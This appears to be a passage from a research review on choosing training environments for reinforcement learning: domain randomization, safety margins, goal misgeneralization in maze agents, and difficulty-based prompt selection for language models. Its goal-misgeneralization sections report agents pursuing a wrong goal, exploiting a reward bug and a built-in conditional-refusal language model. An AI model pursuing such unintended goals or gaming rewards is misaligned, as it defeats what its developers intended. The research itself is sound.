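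SAMPLR also needs a good belief model and a simulator that can return to an exact state. The racing experiment used a perfect belief model, and training took 42 hours instead of 24. If the assumed deployment distribution is wrong, both remedies will train the agent for the wrong conditions. Where possible, it may be easier to measure the hidden parameter with a sensor or have the agent infer it. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), for instance, estimates hidden physical parameters while the agent acts.

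### Implausible combinations

Even if each parameter has a realistic range, independent draws can combine values that never occur together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such combinations can teach the wrong invariances, meaning that the agent learns to ignore differences that matter or to allow for ones that don't exist. The survey *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) found no research suggesting that physically implausible simulations help, but noted that most randomization methods can't rule them out. Sampling harder environments more often may make implausible ones more common in training, because strange physics is often hard to handle.

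Independent draws also miss combinations that are common in reality. A low battery weakens all of a robot's motors together, but if a simulator draws the strength of 12 motors independently, all of them fall in the weakest fifth of their ranges only about four times in a billion episodes. Drawing one battery level and calculating all 12 strengths from it would solve this.

The same approach works for mass and inertia (a body's resistance to being turned). *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) varies object mass between 0.4 and 1.2 kg and scales inertia with it. The ratio of the two is constant for an object of fixed shape whose density changes evenly, but it would vary ninefold if both varied threefold independently.

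The constraints are more complicated for a robot's limbs, because the mass, centre of mass and inertia must all be possible for the same body. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) combines these quantities in a four-by-four matrix J. The body is physically possible if J is positive definite, which is true exactly when J = LLᵀ for some invertible matrix L. The method changes L rather than the entries of J, so every draw gives a possible body. Each change corresponds to stretching or shifting the limb and scaling its density.

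The sampler in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* uses the agent's returns to learn which combinations the agent can handle. Those may not be the combinations that exist in reality, so learning from returns doesn't solve this problem.

### Excessive caution

Caution makes sense when the agent can't tell which environment it is in and a mistake would have serious consequences. It becomes excessive when dangerous conditions are much more common in training than in use. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that very broad training ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in deployment. It adds that a range containing the true value helps little if the sampler almost never draws values near it.

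Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, measured how the width of the ranges affects a humanoid robot. The narrow ranges varied the mass of each link by ±20% and the wide ranges by ±60%, with similar changes to other parameters. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Sideways movement and turning were about the same in all three cases.

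The researchers attribute the larger error with wide ranges to the agent's caution, but an agent that learned less well over a wide range could produce the same error. Narrow ranges did even more harm, so shrinking every range is not a reliable fix. It is better to find out which values are realistic.

### Fitting ranges to real data

Offline domain randomization uses recordings from the real system to choose the training distribution before the agent starts learning. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a normal distribution over the parameters, with mean μ and covariance C. Each recording i consists of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and the next state s′ᵢ. The fit chooses μ and C to maximize

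Σᵢ log E over θ ~ N(μ, C) of [ P_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that a simulator with parameters θ would produce the recorded next state. A distribution scores well if its simulators make the recordings likely. The agent then trains on environments drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the mean approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero, so with unlimited data the method stops randomizing and only estimates the parameters. Under some basic conditions on the simulator and the data, the probability of an error above any given size goes to zero (weak consistency). If the fit also changes smoothly with the parameters, the estimate converges with probability one (strong consistency).

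The theorems assume that the true parameters are fixed and that some setting of the simulator matches reality. The first assumption holds for the mass of a robot's arm but not for the amount of ice on a road, which varies from day to day, so recordings from one dry afternoon aren't enough to estimate how often the road freezes.

The data must also distinguish the parameters. If a cart's acceleration is its motor force divided by its mass, doubling both gives the same motion, so no number of such recordings can separate force from mass. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches the set of settings that explain the data equally well, without necessarily picking the true one. Training on the whole set is sensible in this case, as is recording a different movement that separates the parameters. If no setting matches reality, the estimate approaches the best-fitting ones,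 which may not be physically correct.

*Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. A robot pushed an object while a planner ran eight simulations with different physics and gave more weight to those that matched the observed motion. Simulated objects with low mass or friction overshot and built up large errors. Heavy ones moved less, so they could look accurate even when wrong, and the weighting drifted towards simulations with heavy, high-friction objects. The distance at which the simulator registers contact gave a more useful signal because it directly affected when the push began.

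Another approach judges parameter values by whether they produce a policy that works. *ArtManip* (2026) trained a policy at each of several candidate settings for the stiffness and damping of joints in hand-held objects, then tried each policy on real joints. The researchers kept the settings whose policies could move the joint and built the training range around them, without assuming that the range contained the true physical values. This method allows for other errors in the simulator, but it requires a training run and real trials for every candidate.

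A fitted distribution can also improve an adaptive sampler. It can supply the rates for hidden parameters, if the recordings cover enough different conditions, and it can exclude combinations too unlikely to be worth practising.

### Close simulators and unsafe agents

A good fit doesn't guarantee safety. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality and the trained agent is still unsafe. The agent chooses once between two actions. Each can lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs a safety cost at every later step. With an error of one percentage point, the probabilities of reaching that state are:

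| Action | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 51% |

If the safety limit corresponds to 51%, an agent that maximizes reward chooses A, which meets the limit exactly in every simulator but exceeds it in reality. Only B is actually safe. Changing how often the agent trains in each simulator cannot help, because all the simulators contain the same error. The violation is small and shrinks with the error, so the example mainly shows the danger of leaving no safety margin. In longer tasks, small errors at each step can add up to a much larger one.

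SPiDR creates a margin by adding a penalty to the safety cost. At every step, it runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state with the same action, then measures how much their predicted next states vary. The penalty is this variance multiplied by a constant λ, so the agent becomes cautious mainly where the simulators' predictions differ.

As and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, using five training runs per method. Ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both real machines, while SPiDR met them on both. Despite SPiDR's extra caution, the four-legged robot performed about as well as it did with domain randomization, and the car performed better because it stopped overshooting its target.

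An error that all the simulators share does not increase the penalty, because it adds nothing to their disagreement. The constant λ has to be large enough to compensate for such errors, so choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the simulators are.

Cha and colleagues instead trained their humanoid with errors that the simulator's own parameters can't produce. At the start of each episode, they gave a small neural network random weights and used its output to disturb the torque at every joint, depending on the robot's state. They then tested the real robot with different feet and extra batteries, walking on a soft gym mat. The policies from all three training runs with ordinary randomization failed, while those from all three runs with the random networks walked steadily.

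## Finding rare situations that reveal a wrongly learned goal

Practising too often in rare conditions can give an agent false expectations, as on the icy bridges, but it can also correct a wrongly learned goal. An agent may pursue the wrong goal and still earn nearly full return in training, because only a few unusual environments reveal the mistake.

### The mouse and the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still finds its way expertly to the corner and doesn't get the cheese.

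In goal misgeneralization, an agent's skills carry over to a new situation, but it acts as if it were maximizing a different reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the skills don't carry over, for example because a change in contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. In an example from Google DeepMind (2022), an agent had to visit spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe its negative reward.

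### Why average return can leave the wrong goal in place

An environment is ordinary if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. An environment is revealing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return. Revealing environments make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. V(π; train) and V(π; deploy) are the average returns of policy π for the true goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

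Training seldom finds the best policy exactly, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and has

V(π; deploy) < max over π′ of V(π′; deploy) − βC

The proof uses a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. By definition, this policy loses nothing in ordinary environments, and it loses at most 1 in each revealing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. Since α ≤ ε, training can stop with this policy. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of environments. With α = 1%, β = 100% and C = 0.9, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

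More precise training helps because if the average loss in training is at most ε, the average loss in the revealing training environments is at most ε/α. At α = 1%, getting within 0.001 of the best average return keeps that loss to at most 0.1. At α = 0.001%, the same precision gives a bound of 100, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

### Which goal the agent picks up

The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a grid world with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place otherwise. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and only later learned the more complex policy of going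 straight to the cheese. If revealing episodes are rare, going straight to the cheese raises the average return very little, so training may end before the agent learns to do it.

The goal an agent learns also depends on what it notices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 108 agents that had learned to reach one object in a maze, or two different objects in succession. When the agents had to choose between new objects, shape generally guided the choice more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, which may be a reason to look for revealing environments early. But the second stage contained only the second object, so it gave the agents no reason to give up the old preference, whereas a maze with the cheese away from the corner gives an agent a reason to stop preferring the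 corner.

### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

A mouse that sits in the corner has a regret close to 1 in a revealing maze and close to 0 in an ordinary one. A sampler that favors high-regret mazes should keep drawing revealing mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese, however rare those mazes were at first.

The second theorem concerns policies that are close to minimax regret, meaning that their largest regret in any environment is within ε of the smallest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every such policy has

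V(π; deploy) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; deploy) − ε

whatever α and β are. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment. One policy could then act optimally in every environment, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each environment, and so is its average over any mixture of them. If the sampler finds environments only within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

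The same ε in the two theorems doesn't represent the same amount of training, because getting within ε of the best return in every environment is much harder than getting within ε on average. Experiments are needed to show whether real samplers come close enough to benefit.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds in which the mouse moves through a grid of 13 by 13 squares with random walls:

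| World | Ordinary maze | Revealing maze | Wrong goal | Revealing share that fixed sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

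In the third environment, opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests earn reward. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. They compared fixed sampling, which draws mazes from this mixture throughout, with robust Prioritized Level Replay, which replays high-regret mazes, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran both regret methods with two scores, estimated and exact regret. Estimated regret was the highest return ever seen in a maze minus the agent's current average there. Exact regret used the best possible return, which a program computed, instead of the highest seen. For keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 orders of collecting them per maze.

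When the share of revealing mazes was below the value in the last column, agents trained with fixed sampling still did well in ordinary mazes. In revealing mazes, they scored highly on the wrong goal, so they had kept their skill but used it to pursue that goal. Regret-based samplers usually drew revealing mazes more often than the mixture did, and their agents learned the true goal at lower shares. With the cheese in the corner, all of these agents learned it at a 1% share, and some did at lower shares.

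ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds even when only 0.001% of sampled mazes were revealing. At that share, 200 million steps of fixed sampling include about 1.6 million mazes, of which about 16 are revealing. ACCEL generated about as many new mazes in the two cheese worlds. Its edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, so it had to find the few revealing mazes and make more by editing them.

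All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret methods needed extra steps for scoring and took about twice as long. Extra time alone does not explain their advantage. When the researchers continued fixed sampling in the dish world for 1.5 billion steps, it eventually corrected the goal at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it remained worse than most regret methods were after 200 million steps.

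The results in the dish world also depended heavily on what the mouse saw. It received the maze as a stack of grids, with the dish marked in six of them and the cheese in one. When the researchers marked the dish in only one grid, every method was fairly robust, including fixed sampling at small shares. The 1% threshold therefore depends on this deliberate bias towards the dish and doesn't transfer to other tasks.

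Choosing mazes by low return did not work. In the corner world, for most shares of revealing mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes in the sampler's buffer, compared with 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### Why ACCEL lost to fixed sampling with keys and chests

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than fixed sampling in the keys-and-chests world. The estimate depends on the best return the agent has achieved, and an agent seldom does well by luck in a maze with few chests.

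Suppose a mouse hoards keys in a revealing maze and has never opened more than one of the three chests. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary maze, it once opened three chests and now averages two, so the estimate is 1 and the sampler picks that maze. ACCEL then makes edited copies of the ordinary maze, which are also ordinary, and these replace the revealing mazes in the buffer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL's flexibility did more harm than good here, and that the biased estimate harmed ACCEL even more than it harmed robust replay.

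The same algorithm succeeded with exact regret, which is good evidence that the estimate caused the failure. This explanation also fits the finding of Rutherford and colleagues that practical estimates are poor guides to regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new estimate that identifies challenging environments better and produces better agents, especially in large environments. Keys and chests would be a useful test of the new estimate.

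### Environments outside the sampler's reach

The guarantee covers only environments that the sampler can produce. If the generator never puts the cheese outside the corner and the edits never move it, no score can help the sampler find a maze that distinguishes going to the cheese from going to the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar point. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment. A training procedure that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in those environments may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

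In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case with a language model. They first taught it two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. One was to answer correctly when a question had label A and refuse when it had label B, and the other was the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered it to zero on the same questions with label B. This shows that a model's training score can rise while it fails completely outside the training set. Because the researchers built this failure in, it is little evidence of how often such failures arise naturally.

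The simplest remedy is to let the sampler separately vary features that normally occur together. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL trained agents that pursued the true goal even though the generator produced no revealing mazes. Limited variation can also help. In another test, the cheese in the revealing mazes appeared only in a region around the corner. Fixed sampling did badly whatever the size of the region, while the regret methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze.

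A designer who suspects a shortcut can directly build a case that would reveal it. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running code. The factual questions also had irrelevant formatting. When the researchers added that formatting to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. Such combinations are easy to test, but someone has to think of the shortcut first, whereas a regret-based sampler can find one that nobody suspected.

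### Wrong rewards and hidden differences

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the environments that reveal the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail, since designers are most likely to make mistakes in unusual situations. If the simulator rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse has no regret in those environments, so the sampler does not prioritize them.

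A regret-seeking sampler can make a rare error worse. Suppose a bug in one maze in 10,000 rewards the agent for pushing against a wall. Fixed sampling would almost never show the agent this maze. But if the agent discovers the bug by accident, the best return on record jumps, which raises the estimated regret, and a regret-seeking sampler keeps replaying the maze until the agent has learned to exploit the bug. Watching some episodes from the environments with the highest estimated regret before training on them for long can help catch such errors.

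If the agent can't see which environment it is in, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens. For example, if the sampler can also choose the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, a mouse that ignores cheese worth 1 still counts as following a minimax-regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with the stricter objective behind ReMiDi.

### Would learnability find the wrong goal?

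Learnability, p(1 − p), is an obvious alternative when regret is hard to estimate. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied it as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and no such study seems to have appeared since.

The learnability formula gives some idea of how a learnability sampler would rank the revealing mazes. While the mouse always goes to the corner and stays there, these mazes score zero on both learnability and estimated regret. Once the mouse starts to come across the cheese by accident, their estimated regret jumps but their learnability stays low, so the sampler would still rank half-learned ordinary mazes higher. The revealing mazes would rank highest only after the mouse had almost mastered the ordinary ones.

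Even then, Sampling For Learnability could only slightly increase the share of revealing mazes. If 1% of mazes are revealing, the 5,000 it scores by default would include about 50, enough to fill 5% of its 1,000-maze buffer. Since half of each training batch is random, their share of training would rise from 1% to about 3%, still below the roughly 10% that fixed sampling needed in two of the three worlds. If only 0.001% of mazes were revealing, about one refill in 20 would include one, and the algorithm would discard it at the next refill. A lasting buffer scored by learnability, combined with ACCEL's edits, would give rare mazes a better chance to accumulate.

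## Choosing training problems for language models by difficulty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result. The reward is 1 if the program accepts the model's answer and 0 otherwise. The model is the agent, and each problem, or prompt, serves as an environment. The model's success rate on a prompt is called the pass rate, p. If the answer key is right, the regret is 1 − p.

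### Where prompts differ from simulator settings

A simulator can keep generating new environments, but prompts come from a finite pool. Published studies use pools ranging from 125 puzzles to about 35,500 maths problems. Training can go through such a pool several times, so even uniform sampling eventually reaches every useful prompt.

Prompts also have no continuous parameters, such as friction, that a sampler could change slightly. Two problems with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. Some methods convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and assume that prompts with similar embeddings have similar pass rates. These methods use distance between embeddings as a rough substitute for distance between parameter settings.

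Prompts can be edited in some tasks. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares two of the model's answers and adds a requirement to the prompt if they are equally good. Training on the edited prompts gave an average score of 52.0 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for the unedited prompts. A second language model graded the answers in that work, but adding a condition to a maths problem would usually change its solution, so someone would have to supply a new answer key.

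The largest practical difference from the mazes of Rutherford and colleagues is the time an attempt takes. In the mazes, scoring environments took a small fraction of the time that training did. With language models, generating answers takes longer than training on them. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. In each training step, writing the answers took about 2,780 seconds and the main calculations for the update took about 890. A sampler that tested thousands of prompts before choosing a few would use most of its computing time on testing.

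### When a group of answers teaches nothing

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The prompt then gives the model no reward signal, although generating the answers took as much compute as usual.

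A group is useful only if it is mixed. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO*,

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

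The table is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 0.95 gives the same chances as 0.05. With two answers, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability. With eight answers, the curve is much flatter in the middle, so a sampler gains little by choosing prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 instead of 0.2, but a lot by avoiding those near 0 or 1.

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they affect the model. A single correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when four are correct. Training therefore reinforces a rare success on a hard prompt most strongly, which helps if the reasoning is sound and does harm if the answer was a lucky guess.

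### Discarding uniform groups

The simplest design is the filter in DAPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025. The filter drops prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and builds each update from the rest. The dropped answers would have had zero advantage anyway, so the filter's main effect is to fill the batch with answers that provide a training signal.

Uniform groups can be filtered out only after the model has written the answers. If 40% of prompts give mixed groups, filling a batch of 128 takes an average of 320 prompts. At eight answers each, the model writes 2,560 answers and discards 1,536. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this overhead can cancel the gain in efficiency. Comparing methods at equal numbers of updates would hide the extra answers, just as it hides the extra simulator steps that some samplers need.

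Other methods try to predict which groups will have uniform rewards. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses a prompt's reward history to predict whether it will stay uninformative but keeps some probability of trying it again. That probability serves the same purpose as the share of uniform sampling in a simulator sampler. *ThinkPrior* itself uses outside information about difficulty, so it can choose prompts before the model has any history with them.

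### Favouring medium difficulty

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, sample prompts according to their estimated failure rate d. Their formula uses a symmetric Beta distribution, which amounts to

P(prompt) ∝ [d(1 − d)]^(κ/2)

Since d = 1 − p, the expression in brackets is the learnability. At κ = 0 the sampler is uniform, and at κ = 2 it draws prompts in proportion to learnability. The researchers intend the formula to favour prompts of medium difficulty while keeping hard ones, as well as easy ones to guard against forgetting. But they set κ to 100, which raises learnability to the 50th power. The sampler is then nearly two million times as likely to draw a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.5 as one at 0.75. Easy and hard prompts stay in the pool, but the sampler rarely draws one unless its estimated pass rate is wrong. A much smaller κ is worth trying if protection against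 forgetting matters.

To estimate d without writing new answers, DARE reuses old ones. It gives each stored answer a weight wₖ, the probability that the current model would write it divided by the probability under the model that did, within limits:

estimated failure rate = Σₖ wₖ(1 − rₖ) / Σₖ wₖ

Suppose the store holds two wrong answers, each with a weight of 0.5, and one correct answer with a weight of 2. The plain failure rate is 67%, but the corrected estimate is 33%, because the current model is more likely to write the correct answer than its predecessor was.

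DARE also trains the model differently on easy and hard prompts. The model writes four answers to each easy prompt, with a small penalty for length. It writes 16 to each hard prompt, some of them with a past correct answer as a hint if one exists. If the code follows the published formula, the sampler seldom draws easy or hard prompts, so it is unclear how much this treatment contributes to the full method.

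### Predicting pass rates before spending answers

*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) separates the choice of which prompts to use from the choice of how many answers to generate for each. VIP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, addresses only the second. It takes an ordinary batch of prompts and divides a fixed number of answers among them.

VIP predicts each pass rate from recent results on prompts with similar embeddings, then tries to make the update as little affected by chance as possible. For a GRPO variant called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, the researchers show that under some simplifying assumptions the variance from a prompt with n answers is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). The total is smallest when

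n − 1 ∝ √(p(1 − p))

within a lower and an upper limit on n. With 16 answers to divide between two prompts with predicted pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1, VIP would write about ten for the first and six for the second. The predictions and the allocation add only about 1% to training time.

VIP samples few answers to the hardest prompts because their results vary little, while DARE samples extra answers to find a first success. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of three answers includes both correct and incorrect ones 14% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. VIP's rule suits a pool with plenty of medium-difficulty prompts. If most of the pool is hard, sampling so few answers to hard prompts could leave the model with very little to learn from.

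Model-predictive task sampling uses a small network to choose prompts. The network learns from past results to predict the model's performance, then scores a large set of candidates without running the model on them. The model then trains on the candidates whose predicted performance is closest to a target. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to both simulators and prompts. For simulators, the target is the worst predicted performance in the set, and for prompts it is a pass rate of about 0.5. This difference makes sense because a walking robot can learn from a poor return, whereas a language model gets no signal from a group of eight wrong answers.

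Wen and colleagues also address a delay in the usual predictor. It learns how the agent performed before its latest update, but the sampler needs predictions of performance after that update. Their version learns from pairs of consecutive batches to predict the second from the first. In ten runs on the lunar lander, one of the tasks used to test Active Domain Randomization, average return in the worst tenth of environments was 266 with their predictor, 252 with the older one, and 186 without prioritized sampling.

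### Extra practice in weak applications

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Its sampler estimates difficulty for whole application domains, where there are more results to average than for any single task:

1. Calculate the recent success rate in each domain, leaving out domains with too few attempts or too many technical errors.
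2. Call a domain weak if its rate is below the overall rate by at least a fixed margin.
3. Draw part of each batch from the weak domains, with a cap on each. Among tasks of similar priority, prefer those that recently gave mixed groups.
4. Draw the rest in the normal proportions of the training set.

Leaving out domains with many technical errors keeps the sampler from counting a crashed program as a weakness of the agent. The preference for mixed groups also matters, since a domain can have a low success rate simply because most of its tasks are too hard for the agent.

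### Gains over uniform sampling

The table compares accuracy with and without several of these methods. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, AIME is a hard maths competition with 30 questions a year, and Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The DARE baseline used eight answers per prompt. In the VIP comparisons, the runs with and without VIP both averaged eight answers per prompt over two passes through the data.

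| Method | Model | Training problems | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE's estimates, selection only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35,512 maths problems | MATH-500 | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| DARE, all parts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | The same | MATH-500 | 67.4% | 72.6% |
| VIP with RLOO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO-Math-17k | AIME 2024 | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| VIP with RLOO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17k | AIME 2024 | 18% | 20% |
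| VIP with Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO-Math-17k | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| GRESO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20,000 Countdown problems | Countdown | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Predictive sampling with look-ahead | Qwen3-4B-Base | The same | Countdown | 62.5% | 65.4% |

VIP improved most, but not all, of the scores that Nguyen and colleagues report. Its largest gain in the table is over a weak baseline, since the same small model reached 7.9% with Dr. GRPO without VIP. On Countdown, one earlier predictive method, PCL, ended at 61.9%, slightly below uniform sampling, and Wen and colleagues give no error bars for any of these scores.

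The first row comes from the most useful experiment on selection alone, in which Zhou and colleagues kept the training algorithm fixed and compared random prompts with prompts that six different estimators rated as medium difficulty. Final accuracy was 67.4% with random selection and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the estimators. Each score has a standard error of about two points on 500 questions, so the differences could be due to chance. However, with most of the estimators, the model reached a given accuracy in fewer training steps and less time than with random selection.

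Poor estimates could explain part of this result. Apart from DARE's own, the estimates were off by more than 0.25 on average, while two fresh sets of answers from the same model differed by about 0.17. The errors also grew after roughly 40 training steps. But DARE's more accurate estimates led to the same 69.8% as asking the model itself to judge difficulty, so better estimates alone may not raise final accuracy much. (The gains that Zhou and colleagues list for the parts of DARE on a 7B model are hard to use, because the baseline scores there repeat those of the 1.5B model.)

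*UI-Mate* reports a similar pattern in a different task. Its sampler did not consistently improve final success, but training often reached comparable performance in less than half the updates. The training also used a method for crediting individual decisions, so the sampler's share of the speed-up is unknown.

A finite pool of problems makes this pattern likely. If random selection produces mixed groups 40% of the time and a sampler raises that to 80%, the sampler provides the same number of useful groups in half the time. The advantage shrinks once models trained with either method have learned most of what they can from the pool. A developer with a fixed computing budget may still want the faster method, especially if training would otherwise stop early.

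### The case for the hardest prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend something that seems to contradict the preference for medium difficulty. They asked which tenth of a pool to use when a developer can afford answer keys for only that many problems. Before training, they had each model try every problem several times (five times for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions). They then trained with GRPO on the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The table shows the gain in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of training steps with a mixed group:

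| Training problems | Qwen3-4B, gain | Qwen3-4B, mixed | Llama-3.1-8B, gain | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 | 4% | 36.5 | 21% |
| Medium | 26.7 | 25% | 39.4 | 42% |
| Hardest | 34.2 | 34% | 40.3 | 55% |
| Random | 29.5 | 19% | 39.4 | 39% |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for every model, but it beat random selection by much less than it beat training on easy problems. On GSM8K, the margin over random selection ranged from about one point to just under five across four models. It was larger on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, up to 15 points, though a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems. The researchers also report that the model trained on the hardest problems did better on a harder competition, but the improvement was one question out of 15.

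*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on problems sorted by success rate over eight attempts before training. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and problems the model had failed all eight times helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set, which suggests that the hard ones did some harm.

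The study then trained the models on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Hard ones sometimes helped, but many made the model worse than before training. In one example, the model answered a geometry question with the correct number and no reasoning. GRPO rewards such an answer like any other correct one, and gives it a large advantage because correct answers to hard problems are rare.

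### What could reconcile the results

The two studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". In the May 2026 study, a hard problem is one the model never solved in eight attempts. Pikus and colleagues used the hardest tenth of a pool, whatever its pass rates. Qwen3-4B got mixed groups on a third of its training steps with that tenth, so it must have been able to solve many of the problems at least some of the time. Their "medium" problems were near the middle of the ranking, and the low share of mixed groups suggests that the model had already mastered many of them. Across their experiments, the gain rose with the share of mixed groups, as the formula predicts.

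The starting model matters for the same reason. Llama-3.1-8B began with a much lower score on GSM8K, so it sometimes failed problems even in its easiest tenth, and all four choices worked almost equally well. A developer who follows the advice to train on the hardest tenth, but with a weaker model or a harder pool, could end up with problems that give no signal.

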